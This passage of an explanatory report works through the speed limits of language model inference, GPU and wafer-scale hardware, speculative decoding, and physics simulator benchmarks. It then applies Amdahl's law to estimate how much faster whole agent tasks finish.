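Each time a model writes a token, it reads its weights and also the notes it has stored on every earlier token, which save it from processing the whole text again. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the notes for a text of 100,000 tokens take up 36 billion bytes, compared with 244 billion for the weights. With seven or more such texts in a batch, the chips spend more time reading notes than weights. Because the notes grow with the text, an agent that has been working for hours can write more slowly than it did at the start.

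In a mixture-of-experts model, most of the weights belong to separate groups called experts. Each token uses only a few experts, so the chips read fewer weights than the model's size suggests. If each token uses one expert in 32, the chips read about 3% of the expert weights for a single user's token. But different users' tokens need different experts. With 100 users in a batch, the chips have to read about 96% of the expert weights, so much of the speed advantage disappears when many people share the machine.

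Erdil used the fuller model to calculate the highest speed at which H100s could run each of five language models, regardless of cost. The figures assume one user at a time and a small model that drafts tokens for the large one, a method explained below.

| Model | Maximum tokens per second | Number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 215 | 14 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 199 | 125 |
| Llama 3 70B | 189 | 24 |
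| Llama 3.1 405B | 122 | 48 |
| GPT-4 (reported design) | 106 | 460 |

For models that use all their weights for every token, Erdil found that speed falls roughly with the square root of size, so a model with four times as many parameters generates tokens about half as fast. One company served an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 400 tokens a second. Scaling from that speed gives 135 tokens a second for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 56 for one with 405 billion. The fastest services on Nvidia hardware ran at about these speeds in 2024.

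Erdil calculated that the maximum speed for Llama 3 70B rose only 45% over two generations of GPUs, from 105 tokens a second on the V100 to 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100.

### Keeping the weights on the processor

One way to get around the memory limit is to store the weights on the processor itself, in a faster type of memory called SRAM. SRAM takes up so much space that an ordinary chip can hold only a small part of a large model, so designers use either many chips or one enormous one.

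Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX splits a model across many chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, a report from a chip industry conference, each chip has about 500 million bytes of SRAM, and a rack of 256 chips reads a total of 40,000 terabytes per second. A message between chips takes 0.35 microseconds, and software plans every operation in advance, down to the clock cycle. But holding a model with 31 billion one-byte weights in SRAM takes about 62 chips, and a model with a trillion would need about 2,000.

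Manufacturers normally cut a disc of silicon, called a wafer, into many separate chips, but Cerebras uses almost the whole wafer as a single processor. The wafer in its CS-3 system has 900,000 cores (small processing units) and 44 gigabytes of SRAM. It can read the SRAM at 21,000 terabytes a second, over 6,000 times as fast as an H100 reads its memory.

Large models still need several wafers. Cerebras gives each wafer a set of complete layers, so the wafers don't have to combine partial results after every multiplication. Each wafer passes its output to the next, so they can't work on the same token at once, and the speed depends on how fast each wafer gets through its own layers. While a wafer waits for the next token of one text, it can work on other users' texts.

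Reading weights from such fast memory takes up little of the time needed to generate a token. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would fill 23 of these wafers, and reading every weight once would take about 48 microseconds. If nothing else took time, the model could generate about 21,000 tokens a second. The trillion-parameter models that Cerebras serves are far slower, so most of their time must go to arithmetic, communication and other delays. Erdil noticed a similar gap with an earlier Groq chip, which could read its memory 24 times as fast as an H100 but generated tokens only two to three times as fast as the best Nvidia service.

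Clock speed still matters for a given design. Cerebras's newer system, CS-4, uses the same generation of wafer as CS-3 but runs it with more power and a faster clock. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) says this doubles the tokens per second each user gets. Cerebras has also reduced the delay between wafers to 2 microseconds, according to its CS-4 product page.

### Drafting and checking

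Another way to write faster is to get several tokens from each reading of the weights. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model can do this because it has the whole draft in front of it, just as it has the whole of a prompt. Erdil describes the procedure in these steps:

1. The small model drafts a fixed number of tokens, say five, and the computer records the probability it gave to each.
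2. The large model calculates its own probability for each drafted token.
3. If the large model gave a token at least as high a probability as the small one did, the computer keeps it. Otherwise it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's figure divided by the small model's. For example, if the small model gave 50% and the large model 40%, the token has an 80% chance of staying.
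4. At the first rejected token, the computer discards the rest of the draft. It chooses a replacement from the tokens that the large model rated as more likely than the small model did, in proportion to the difference, and the small model starts a new draft from there.

The rule in steps 3 and 4 gives every possible text the same probability it would have if the large model had written it alone. Speculative decoding therefore speeds up the large model itself, unlike replacing it with a smaller one.

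The gain depends on how often the two models agree. Let a be the chance that the computer keeps a drafted token, n the number of tokens in each draft, T the time for one pass of the large model and t the time for one pass of the small one. Then:

average time per token = (1 − a) × (T + n × t) ÷ (1 − aⁿ)

Suppose the large model takes 10 milliseconds per pass and the small one takes 1. Without drafts, the large model writes 100 tokens a second. With drafts of five tokens and an 80% chance of keeping each, the average time per token falls to about 4.5 milliseconds, or 224 tokens a second. Drafts of 20 tokens would bring the speed down to about 165 tokens a second, because the small model would spend too long on tokens that the computer discards.

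For pairs of Llama models, Erdil measured a 70% to 90% chance that the larger model accepts a token drafted by the smaller one. At 80%, the fuller model of inference predicts that drafting roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B, from 35 to 71 tokens a second, at a similar cost.

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, a post on Gwern Branwen's website, argues that all these methods are still far from the limit. It starts from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that ran on Cerebras hardware at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in 1.5 seconds. The post suggests building the weights permanently into the chip's circuits, running chips at higher clock speeds with stronger cooling, and designing programming languages that need fewer tokens. It guesses that the same task might take 10 milliseconds with every improvement combined.

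Nobody has tested that combination. Several of the post's suggestions, such as removing layers or shortening the chain of thought, might produce a program sooner, but they would change the model or what it writes rather than just run the same model faster.

### Speeds in late 2026

OpenAI says Ultrafast mode writes up to 750 tokens a second, 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54. That is close to Erdil's estimate of 50 for an efficiently used GPU. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026), a post for Cerebras, puts Ultrafast at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5 and five times that of Opus 4.8 in its fast mode. The comparison comes from the company selling the hardware, although the other models' speeds come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm.

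OpenAI has since extended Ultrafast to the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, according to its developer guide. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that Astra runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at up to eight times its standard speed, partly because OpenAI used its own models to improve the software. Harris doesn't give Astra's speed in tokens per second, so it's unclear how it compares with GPT-5.6 Sol's 750 tokens per second.

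Some models with a trillion parameters are faster still. Hong reported for DigitalToday in May 2026 that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second. A month later, Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) described a similar speed on an ordinary server with eight GPUs. That speed is nearly five times the maximum Erdil calculated for DeepSeek-V3, a smaller model, on H100s. Newer GPUs may explain part of the difference, but Erdil found that each generation added only about 25% at a given cost. Better software has probably removed some of the delays that Erdil assumed were fixed.

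The Xiaomi result also narrows the lead of SRAM machines. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please* had described the top speeds of SRAM machines, thousands of tokens a second, as impossible for chips with separate memory. GPUs have now passed one thousand tokens a second, but the highest speeds still come from SRAM machines running smaller models. Cerebras' CS-4 generated more than 4,400 tokens a second with GPT-OSS-120B, according to Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*.

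| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras CS-3 | up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 | Hong |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | eight GPUs | over 1,000 | Gizchina |
| Gemma 4 31B | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Tom's Hardware |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | Techzine |

Of these figures, Gemma's has the clearest account of how the test worked. Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests one after another, each with about 100,000 tokens of text, to a machine with no other users, and took the median speed. The next fastest service reached 870 tokens a second, but it was public and shared its hardware among customers. In Nvidia's own demonstration, the same model reached 10,996 tokens a second.

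To judge a quoted speed, a buyer needs to know which model the machine ran, how many other users were on it and how long the text was. Future speeds are less certain. For the CS-5, a system planned for 2027, Cerebras' *Ultrafast Frontier Inference* (2026) gives targets of up to 10,000 tokens a second on models such as Gemma 4 31B and up to 5,000 on the largest models.

### Compared with human speech

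At three quarters of a word per token, 750 tokens a second is about 560 words a second, or 34,000 a minute. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so the model writes about 225 times as fast as a person talks. The standard service, at 54 tokens a second, is about 16 times as fast as speech.

Neither number measures how fast the model thinks. People do much of their thinking without putting it into words, and a model may need far more words than a person to reach the same conclusion. Small models also tend to write faster than large ones, but they may never solve a problem that a large one can. Erdil argues that GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5 but could fairly be called the faster thinker on difficult tasks.

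With speculative decoding, the same model on the same machine writes predictable text faster because the computer keeps more of the draft. In the example above, the large model would write about 273 tokens a second if the computer kept 90% of drafted tokens, and about 129 if it kept half. A model may therefore write routine code quickly and slow down at an unusual step, where the most important thinking may happen.

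A better comparison is the time a person and a model take to do the same task equally well. Someone replying to Erdil's 2024 post suggested using the harder of the tasks that both can do. Erdil objected that speed on particular tasks doesn't show how fast a system thinks in general, since by that standard a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. This is a good reason not to generalise from easy tasks, but someone planning a project can still time both on the tasks the project involves.

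Suppose an engineer takes an hour to find a software fault. A model that finds it after writing 90,000 tokens at 750 a second takes two minutes, so it is 30 times as fast. If it needs 900,000 tokens at the same speed, it takes 20 minutes and is only three times as fast. Both figures leave out the time spent running tests and waiting for other software.

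## How fast a simulated world can be made to run

A simulated world advances in time steps, much as a language model advances in tokens. A time step is a short stretch of simulated time, often a hundredth of a second or less, that the program calculates in one go. With steps of a hundredth of a second, the computer has to calculate 100 of them to move a world forward by one second. In general:

real-time factor = steps per wall-clock second in one world × length of a step in seconds

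A world can therefore run faster because the computer gets through more steps, or because each step covers more time.

### Inside a time step

MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter in the manual of a physics simulator that Google DeepMind maintains, describes the whole calculation. The simulator stores the state of the world, which is mainly the position and velocity of every joint and loose object. To advance by one step, it takes the current state and the commands to the robot's motors, and then:

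1. works out where every part of every object is;
2. finds the parts that touch each other;
3. adds up the forces it already knows, such as gravity, springs and the motors;
4. calculates the forces at the contacts, which stop objects from passing through each other;
5. calculates the resulting accelerations, and from them the new velocities and positions.

The equation behind steps 3 to 5 is a version of Newton's "force equals mass times acceleration":

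M × a + c = τ + Jᵀ × f

Here, a is the acceleration of the joints, M describes how the mass is distributed, and c combines gravity and the effects of rotation. τ represents the forces from motors and springs, f represents the contact forces, and Jᵀ converts f into forces on the joints.

The contact forces are the hard part to compute because they depend on each other. In a stack of cubes, the force under the bottom cube depends on how hard every cube above it presses down. A part of the program called the solver starts from a guess at the forces and improves it over several rounds. For typical robots, one of MuJoCo's solvers needs about ten rounds to get an answer that is exact for practical purposes.

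Once the simulator has the acceleration, a simple way to finish a step of length h is:

new velocity = old velocity + h × acceleration
new position = old position + h × new velocity

In reality, a ball falls 4.90 metres in its first second. With steps of a hundredth of a second, these formulas give 4.95 metres. With steps of a thousandth, they give 4.905 metres, so the error is a tenth as large, but the computer has to do ten times as many steps.

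Steps that are too long can also make the simulation unstable. With the simplest methods, the limit is about 2 ÷ ω, where ω is the highest natural frequency in the simulated world, in radians per second. A stiff spring that vibrates 100 times a second needs steps of about 3 milliseconds or less. With steps of 10 milliseconds, the calculated vibration would grow until the numbers became meaningless. In September 2026 MuJoCo gained a method that keeps stiff springs stable at much longer steps, although it damps their motion more than it should.

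### Why simulators run thousands of worlds at once

Each time step starts from the result of the one before, so a computer can't calculate the steps of one world in parallel. It can divide up the work within a step, but a single robot arm involves too little work to occupy a GPU's thousands of cores. Stepping one arm leaves almost all of them idle, according to *Parallel simulation*, a tutorial for the physics simulator Genesis World.

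The usual solution is to advance thousands of copies of the scene together on the GPU. While some cores are idle, adding worlds barely lengthens each step. Once all the cores are busy, more worlds make each step take longer, and the total number of steps per second levels off. Memory can run out before that point.

When MuJoCo Warp, a version of MuJoCo for Nvidia GPUs, runs many worlds together, its solver can stop early only when it has finished with every world, so one world with a difficult collision can delay thousands of easier ones. The program also reserves a fixed amount of space for contacts, and according to MuJoCo's documentation, its behaviour is undefined if a simulation needs more.

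For a single world, an ordinary processor is often the better choice. MuJoCo's developers expect one step to take longer in the Warp version than in the ordinary one, which they optimised for time per step. MJX, an older GPU version, can be ten times slower than ordinary MuJoCo when simulating only one scene, according to its documentation.

### 111,000 times real time in total, slower than real time in each world

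GPUSimBench, the comparison of seven simulators by Zhang and colleagues, shows how much aggregate speed and the real-time factor can differ. In one test, each world contained a Franka Panda, a robot arm common in research, which received a new random target position at every control step. The researchers increased the number of worlds as far as each simulator allowed on a desktop graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory.

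Genesis, the simulator from the tutorial above under its original name, calculated 11.124 million steps a second over 131,072 worlds. Each step covered a hundredth of a second, so:

aggregate speed = 11,124,000 × 0.01 = about 111,000 times real time
real-time factor = 111,240 ÷ 131,072 = 0.85

The card advanced all the worlds together, taking 11.8 milliseconds of wall-clock time to simulate 10 milliseconds in each. In one second, it produced almost 31 hours of robot experience in total, but each arm advanced by no more than 0.85 seconds.

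Isaac Lab, Nvidia's simulator for robot learning, managed 1.851 million steps a second over 32,768 worlds. That is an aggregate speed of about 18,500 and a real-time factor of 0.56. None of the six simulators that could run the arm reached real time in each world:

| Simulator | Worlds | Steps per second | Aggregate speed | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis | 131,072 | 11,124,000 | 111,240 | 0.85 |
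| MuJoCo Warp | 524,288 | 3,541,000 | 35,410 | 0.07 |
| MJX | 524,288 | 1,905,000 | 19,050 | 0.04 |
| Isaac Lab | 32,768 | 1,851,000 | 18,510 | 0.56 |
| ManiSkill | 32,768 | 149,000 | 1,490 | 0.05 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 131,072 | 135,000 | 1,350 | 0.01 |

These figures are for the largest number of worlds each simulator could hold, which is when each world runs slowest. Sample output in Genesis World's *Profiling simulation performance* shows 30,000 worlds running at 1,433 steps a second each. With steps of a hundredth of a second, that is a real-time factor of about 14.

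A single world should run at least as fast alone as it does alongside many others, because the GPU has less to do. An arm like those in the sample output should therefore reach 14 times real time or more on the same machine, but finding out how much more would require a test with a single world. At 14 times real time, an agent could live through a simulated year in 26 days, while at 0.85 times real time it would need over 14 months.

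### The claim of 430,000 times real time

Genesis's developers advertised a much higher speed when they released the simulator in December 2024. The Decoder reported in *"Genesis" speeds up AI robot training with simulations 430,000x faster than reality* that it could run simple simulations at up to 43 million frames a second, where a frame is one time step in one world.

An early version of Genesis World's tutorial *Parallel Simulation* includes the script behind this number. The script places 30,000 Franka arms on flat ground, each in its own world with nothing to pick up or push. It sends them all a single command to move to the same pose, then runs 1,000 steps of 0.01 seconds each. At 43 million frames a second, the whole test takes about 0.7 seconds of wall-clock time.

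The arithmetic is right, since 43 million steps of a hundredth of a second make 430,000 simulated seconds. But this speed is the total across all the arms, and each arm ran at only about 14 times real time. Simulating an arm that moves to one pose and stays there also takes much less computation than simulating a robot handling objects.

Stone Tao, lead author of the paper on the competing simulator ManiSkill3, objected to the claim in a blog post and gave a corrected figure of 0.29 million frames a second, about 150 times lower. Even at that rate, the aggregate speed would be 2,900 times real time.

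Genesis's developers replied with a benchmark report confirming that they had measured the speed announced at release using robot arms in a static setting. The report adds tests with random movements, collisions between parts of the same arm, and grippers holding objects. It also responds to the claim that Genesis was 150 times slower than advertised. *Genesis*, a page on the robot simulator site Simulately, summarises the results. Total speed rose in proportion to the number of simulated worlds, up to more than 32,768 worlds, and Genesis was up to 8.8 times faster than ManiSkill when a gripper held an object and followed a path.

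Zhang and colleagues' later tests are useful because both sides had a simulator to defend. The simulated arms in these tests kept moving and could collide with themselves, and Genesis still reached 11.1 million steps a second. That is about a quarter of the advertised speed and 38 times Tao's figure, though on a different graphics card and with a later version of the software. ManiSkill was about 75 times slower than Genesis in the same test.

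The ranking changed when Zhang and colleagues dropped a stack of 27 cubes on the ground in each world. Genesis ran at 22,340 steps a second over 2,048 worlds, against 73,750 for ManiSkill and 471,890 for Isaac Lab, each over 4,096. The cubes can touch in many more places than the parts of one arm, so this test depends much more on how a simulator handles contacts. MuJoCo Playground ran at 30 steps a second over 256 worlds, so even its aggregate speed was below real time. The 43 million frames measured earlier were a poor guide to how fast Genesis would simulate other scenes.

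### What detail costs

In *CRESSim-Neo*, Ou, Naheen and colleagues (2026) measured how much detail slows a single simulator, which they built for surgical robots. Their simplest test was a cart moving left and right to keep a pole upright. On one graphics card, the simulator calculated 2.03 million steps a second across 8,192 worlds. When a robot pushed a soft object across a surface, the simulator reached only 8,860 steps a second, 229 times slower, and adding worlds beyond around 512 did not increase the speed.

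A cart and a pole are two rigid objects with two joints, while the soft object consists of many particles, and the simulator has to keep each one at the right distance from its neighbours at every step. With 512 worlds, each soft object advances about 17 steps a second, which would be a real-time factor of 0.17 if a step covered a hundredth of a second.

The simulator already gives up some accuracy for speed. Ou and colleagues chose a method that adjusts the positions of particles directly, because they thought more exact methods for soft tissue required too much computation for robot learning. They warn that their method is less accurate when rigid objects touch. They also found that on most of the more computationally demanding tasks, training an agent took about as long as running the simulation alone, so a faster learning algorithm would have saved little time.

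GPUDrive, a driving simulator, calculates over a million steps a second by treating each car as a simple moving shape, with no suspension and no friction between the tyres and the road. *SceneFactory* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave each car a heavy body, four wheels and suspension. It reached a total of 19,250 steps a second across 4,096 cars in 256 worlds, so each car advanced by fewer than five steps a second. This was far slower than GPUDrive, but 127 times faster than a version that handled the cars one at a time.

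Zhu and colleagues then moved trained driving agents between detailed and simplified cars. Agents trained with the detailed physics succeeded in 99.5% of their drives with the simplified cars, but agents trained with the simplified cars succeeded in only 47.3% with the detailed ones. The simplified simulation had let them learn to drive in ways that are impossible for a car with realistic weight and grip.

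Even the detailed simulator leaves out a lot, including hills, parked cars, and any variation in how slippery the road is within a given world. Spigler suggested that a simulation needs detail only where the work requires it. These driving results suggest that it can be hard to know in advance which details the work requires, because the agents trained on simplified cars showed no problem until they drove the more detailed ones.

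Drawing pictures also takes a lot of computing time, because the computer has to draw whatever an agent's camera would show. Genesis AI, a company that the simulator's developers founded, aims to draw a realistic high-definition picture in 4 milliseconds or less on a high-end consumer graphics card, according to *The Role of Simulation in Scalable Robotics* (2026). At 4 milliseconds each, the card can draw 250 pictures a second. If each robot needs 25 pictures per simulated second, the card can support a combined speed across all robots of only 10 times real time. Smaller and rougher pictures are much faster to draw. Some newer worlds consist entirely of pictures that a neural network generates, so they run only as fast as the network does.

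### A real ball and 27 real cubes

A fast simulation is useful only if it behaves enough like the real thing. To test how closely simulators match reality, Zhang and colleagues built a small wooden slope and let a steel ball roll down it into a stack of 27 wooden cubes, each 2 centimetres wide. They recorded where the cubes lay after five seconds, and repeated the experiment 16 times. They then set up the same scene in each simulator, using the measured sizes, weights and friction, and ran 16 worlds.

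To compare the results, they paired each simulated cube with a real one so that the total distance between pairs was as small as possible. The simulator's score is the average distance between pairs, so a perfect match would score zero. They used the same method to compare the worlds within one run and to compare ten separate runs of the same simulation.

| Simulator | Distance from the real cubes | Difference between worlds | Difference between runs |
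|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | 2.5 cm | 4.8 cm | 0 |
| MuJoCo Playground | 3.4 cm | 0 | 1.4 cm |
| MJX | 4.0 cm | 0 | 0 |
| MuJoCo Warp | 4.2 cm | 4.6 cm | 2.2 cm |
| Genesis | 4.8 cm | 0 | 0 |
| Isaac Lab | 5.4 cm | 4.2 cm | 0 |
| Madrona | 211.6 cm | 32.5 cm | 11.5 cm |

In Madrona, the cubes met too little friction and slid away. The other six simulators were off by one to three cube widths. Some of this difference may be chance, since the real cubes also landed differently each time. A second set of 16 real trials would show how much. The simulators also ranked differently on speed and accuracy. ManiSkill came closest to the real cubes but was slow with the arm, while Madrona was the least accurate in this test but the fastest with the falling cubes.

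The last two columns are more surprising, because only Genesis and MJX gave the same result every time, even though every world started in the same state and the researchers had switched off all deliberate randomness. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences to the way GPUs do arithmetic. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and a GPU with thousands of cores doesn't always add them in the same order. If that rounding difference shifts a cube by a billionth of a metre, the cube may then strike its neighbour on a different edge.

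Such differences grow quickly when objects collide. According to MuJoCo's documentation, this happens in any simulator of rigid objects and in the real world. Ordinary MuJoCo repeats a simulation exactly, but only with the same version of the software on the same type of computer. MuJoCo Warp can also repeat one exactly if it runs on an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, but it then loses the GPU's speed.

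Engineers planning a long run should check beforehand whether the simulator can repeat a run exactly. If a robot falls over once in a million trials, they will want to replay the fall to find the cause, and with some simulators it may not happen again. Saving the state of the simulated world at regular intervals helps, because they can restart from shortly before the fall, which gives small differences less time to grow.

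### Worlds made of software

An agent that writes programs works in a computer system with files, a compiler (which turns the text of a program into something the computer can run) and a set of tests, so its world doesn't need simulated physics. The state of this world is the contents of the files and memory, and it advances when the agent runs a command. There is no fixed time step, so the world runs as fast as the programs in it.

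Suppose a program takes 30 seconds to compile and has 600 tests that take a tenth of a second each. Compiling and testing one attempted repair takes 90 seconds if the tests run one after another. If the tests don't depend on each other, 20 processors can run them in 3 seconds, which cuts the total to 33 seconds. Adding more processors would save less than 3 more seconds, because compiling would still take 30.

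Here too, running more copies raises the aggregate speed but not the speed of any one world. With a thousand copies of the system on enough machines, agents could test a thousand different repairs in 33 seconds. But an agent that has to see the result of each attempt before planning the next can make only about 109 attempts an hour.

Engineers can speed up a single copy of a simulation by using faster processors or by avoiding repeated work. For example, a compiler can store compiled code and reuse it for the parts of a program that haven't changed. Genesis AI reports that this cut its simulator's start-up time from minutes to seconds.

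Time spent waiting is easier to remove than time spent computing. A test may check that a website logs users out after 30 minutes of inactivity. If the website reads the time from a clock that the test controls, the test can instantly move the clock forward 30 minutes. This works only if every program involved uses that clock. A payment service run by another company, for example, will still take its usual time to respond.

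Proof checkers are among the most convenient of these worlds. A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from the rules. It doesn't wait for anything outside the computer. If a proof consists of many smaller results, the computer can check independent ones at the same time, and after a change it needs to recheck only the affected results.

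Software worlds also avoid the mismatch between simulation and reality seen with the wooden cubes, because the compiler inside the agent's world can be the same program that engineers use outside. A repair that compiles in one will compile in the other if the versions and settings match. The simulation is less reliable where engineers had to imitate something, such as customers' behaviour or another company's service.

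### What to ask about a "times faster" claim

Genesis AI mentions that the carmaker GM simulates about 100 years of human driving every day. If those years consist of driving around the clock, the aggregate speed is about 36,500 times real time. If they consist of one motorist's typical driving, perhaps an hour a day, it is about 1,500 times real time. To work out how fast each world runs, a buyer would need the total simulated seconds, the wall-clock seconds and the number of worlds.

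Some speed claims compare a simulator with other software instead of with real time, and the result depends heavily on which software is chosen. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023) introduced Madrona in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*. Their GPU simulations ran hundreds to thousands of times as fast as freely available programs for ordinary processors, but only 5 to 33 times as fast as well-optimised programs using 32 processor threads.

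A reported speed also depends on how the seller measured the time. The main processor hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting, so a timer that doesn't account for this can stop before the GPU has finished. According to Genesis World's guide, the simulator's own timings for the separate parts of a step have this problem on GPUs. Tests also usually leave out the first steps, during which the simulator compiles its code. Compiling adds little to a run of several days, but it can take up most of a run of a few seconds.

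The most useful figure for a buyer is the time taken to complete a job like their own, with the same objects, the same images and the agent's computation included. Genesis AI reports that a full test of the models that control its robots takes more than 200 hours on a real robot and less than half an hour in simulation, which makes the simulation at least 400 times faster. That is about a thousandth of the speed in the 2024 headline, but it describes work the company needs to do. The comparison assumes one robot and one operator. With ten of each, the real test would take about 20 hours, and the simulation would be about 40 times faster.

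## Calculating the speed-up of a whole task

A faster model shortens the time an agent spends thinking, and a faster simulated world shortens the time it spends waiting for the simulation. Neither shortens the wait for a laboratory test or a colleague. A planner therefore needs to know how much time a job spends on each of these at the original speed to predict how much sooner the whole job will finish.

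### Amdahl's law

If an agent thinks, acts, waits for the result and then thinks again, its total time is a sum:

total time = thinking + waiting for the simulated world + waiting for everything else

"Everything else" covers whatever faster computers can't speed up, such as laboratory work, people and other companies' services. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes: 70 of thinking, 20 of simulation and 10 of waiting for a person's approval. If the model runs ten times as fast and the simulation four times as fast, the job takes 7 + 5 + 10 = 22 minutes, making it about 4.5 times as fast overall.

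Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, is the same sum with only one part accelerated. Let p be the share of the old time that speeds up and s the factor by which it speeds up. If the old time is 1, the part that stays the same takes 1 − p and the accelerated part takes p ÷ s. Speed-up is old time divided by new time, so:

speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

As s grows, p ÷ s shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1 ÷ (1 − p). If thinking is the only part of the example that speeds up, p is 0.7, and even an infinitely fast model would finish the job only 3.3 times as fast.

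The law assumes that the parts follow one another without overlapping, and that the agent does the same work at both speeds.

### Ultrafast mode on office tasks and exam questions

Ultrafast mode suits this calculation because it runs the same GPT-5.6 Sol on different hardware. Cerebras tested it on GDPval, a set of professional tasks that includes legal, financial and engineering documents. Ultrafast finished them 5.6 times faster than the standard service, although it can write tokens up to 14 times as fast. Rearranging Amdahl's law gives the share of the original time that did not speed up:

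unaccelerated share = (s ÷ S − 1) ÷ (s − 1)

Here, s is the speed-up of the thinking and S is the speed-up of the whole task. With s = 14 and S = 5.6, the share of the original time that does not speed up is 11.5%. In a task that used to take an hour, about 53 minutes of thinking would shrink to just under 4, and the other 7 minutes would stay the same. Those 7 minutes would then make up nearly two thirds of the task. A model that wrote instantly would finish the task 8.7 times faster than the standard service, but only about one and a half times faster than Ultrafast.

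This result assumes that the model wrote 14 times as fast, which OpenAI gives as a maximum. If the average was 8 times, the unaccelerated share was 6% and the limit on the overall speed-up is about 16 times. If the average was 5.6 times, the whole task was accelerated. The unaccelerated share was therefore at most 11.5%, and the limit is at least 8.7 times.

The calculation also assumes that the model wrote about as much text and used its tools about as often in both runs. Er reports that Cerebras ran both versions in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents, at the medium reasoning setting. That makes the comparison fair, but a model can still do the same task differently on a second attempt.

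Cerebras reports a speed-up of 6.9 times on Humanity's Last Exam. The same formula gives an unaccelerated share of 8% and a limit of about 13 times. A smaller share is plausible, since exam questions require more reasoning and less use of tools, but it isn't clear what Cerebras compared Ultrafast with. In Er's earlier account of this exam, Anthropic's Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes to answer 2,500 questions and Ultrafast took 11 hours and 11 minutes, which is almost the same ratio. If the 6.9 comes from a comparison between two different models, we can learn nothing from the 8%, because the models may have written very different amounts of text.

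Amdahl's law can also show when a reported speed-up is too large to come from faster hardware alone. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Ultrafast had cut its investigations of technical incidents from hours to minutes. A cut from two hours to five minutes, for example, would be a 24-fold speed-up. Writing tokens 14 times faster cannot produce that by itself, so the engineers would also have to be working differently. OpenAI says they investigate several possible causes at once.

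### How agents divide their time

In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) timed agents directly, running the agent program Claude Code with two open models on a pair of H100s. The models accounted for 71% to 98% of the running time, and tools for the rest. Agents analysing data hardly waited for tools, while those answering general questions spent up to 29% of their time on them, mainly to fetch web pages.

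*JS²* (2026) similarly contrasts web searches with short programming exercises, where running the finished code takes almost no time. *SPORK* (2026) covers agents that query company databases or browse the web, and *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) includes tasks on a computer's command line. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), coding agents spent less than half their time thinking, partly because the measured time included starting the agent and the isolated computer system it worked in.

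Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed ten kinds of agent in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*. In five of them, tools and other software took about as much time as the language model, or more. The table shows some of these results and the most that a faster model could speed up the whole task, according to Amdahl's law.

| Task | Time outside the model | Limit on speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
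| Short programming exercises | 0.1% | about 770 | *JS²* |
| Data analysis | 2–4% | 25–50 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Databases and web browsing | 16–37% | 2.7–6.3 | *SPORK* |
| Web search | 28–40% | 2.5–3.5 | *JS²* |
| Coding, including start-up | 55–60% | 1.7–1.8 | *AgentCgroup* |
| Operating a desktop computer | over 70% | under 1.4 | Chang and colleagues |
| Machine-learning research | 90% | 1.1 | Chang and colleagues |

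In *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure*, tools took 13% to 48% of the time, and the program that connects the model to its tools took up to another 9%. Timing single calls gives a figure in the same range. *Held While Waiting* (2026) timed 50 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 and 30 calls to two public web services that stood in for tools. The median model call took 4.23 seconds and the median web service call took 0.97 seconds, so an agent that alternated between the two would spend 19% of its time waiting for tools.

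Cerebras's office tasks, with at most 11.5% of the time spent outside the model, are therefore near the favourable end. The share varies too much for a figure from one kind of work to be applied to another, even within a single agent program. When Chang and colleagues gave Claude Code six types of request, the model took up to 90% of the time on some, and tools took up to 84% on others.

The shares also depend on the model's original speed. In another of Chang and colleagues' tests, an agent operating a desktop spent most of its time waiting for the desktop. When the same hardware served four requests at once instead of one, the time per token rose from 7 to 30 milliseconds, and the model became the slowest part. A buyer should therefore measure the shares on the service that the faster one would replace.

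Averages can also hide occasional long waits. On the web-browsing tasks in *SPORK*, half of the tool calls finished within 1.19 seconds, but the slowest 5% took at least 70 seconds, about 59 times the median. A faster model would not shorten these calls.

### Checking the formula against a real run

Chang and colleagues also give enough detail to test Amdahl's law. They ran an agent that searches the web and writes reports, using two versions of DeepSeek V4 for the writing and summarising. V4-Pro wrote 21 tokens a second and V4-Flash wrote 51, or 2.43 times as many. With Pro, the run took 14.0 hours, and language models accounted for 49% of that. Amdahl's law predicts:

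speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.51 + 0.49 ÷ 2.43) = 1.4

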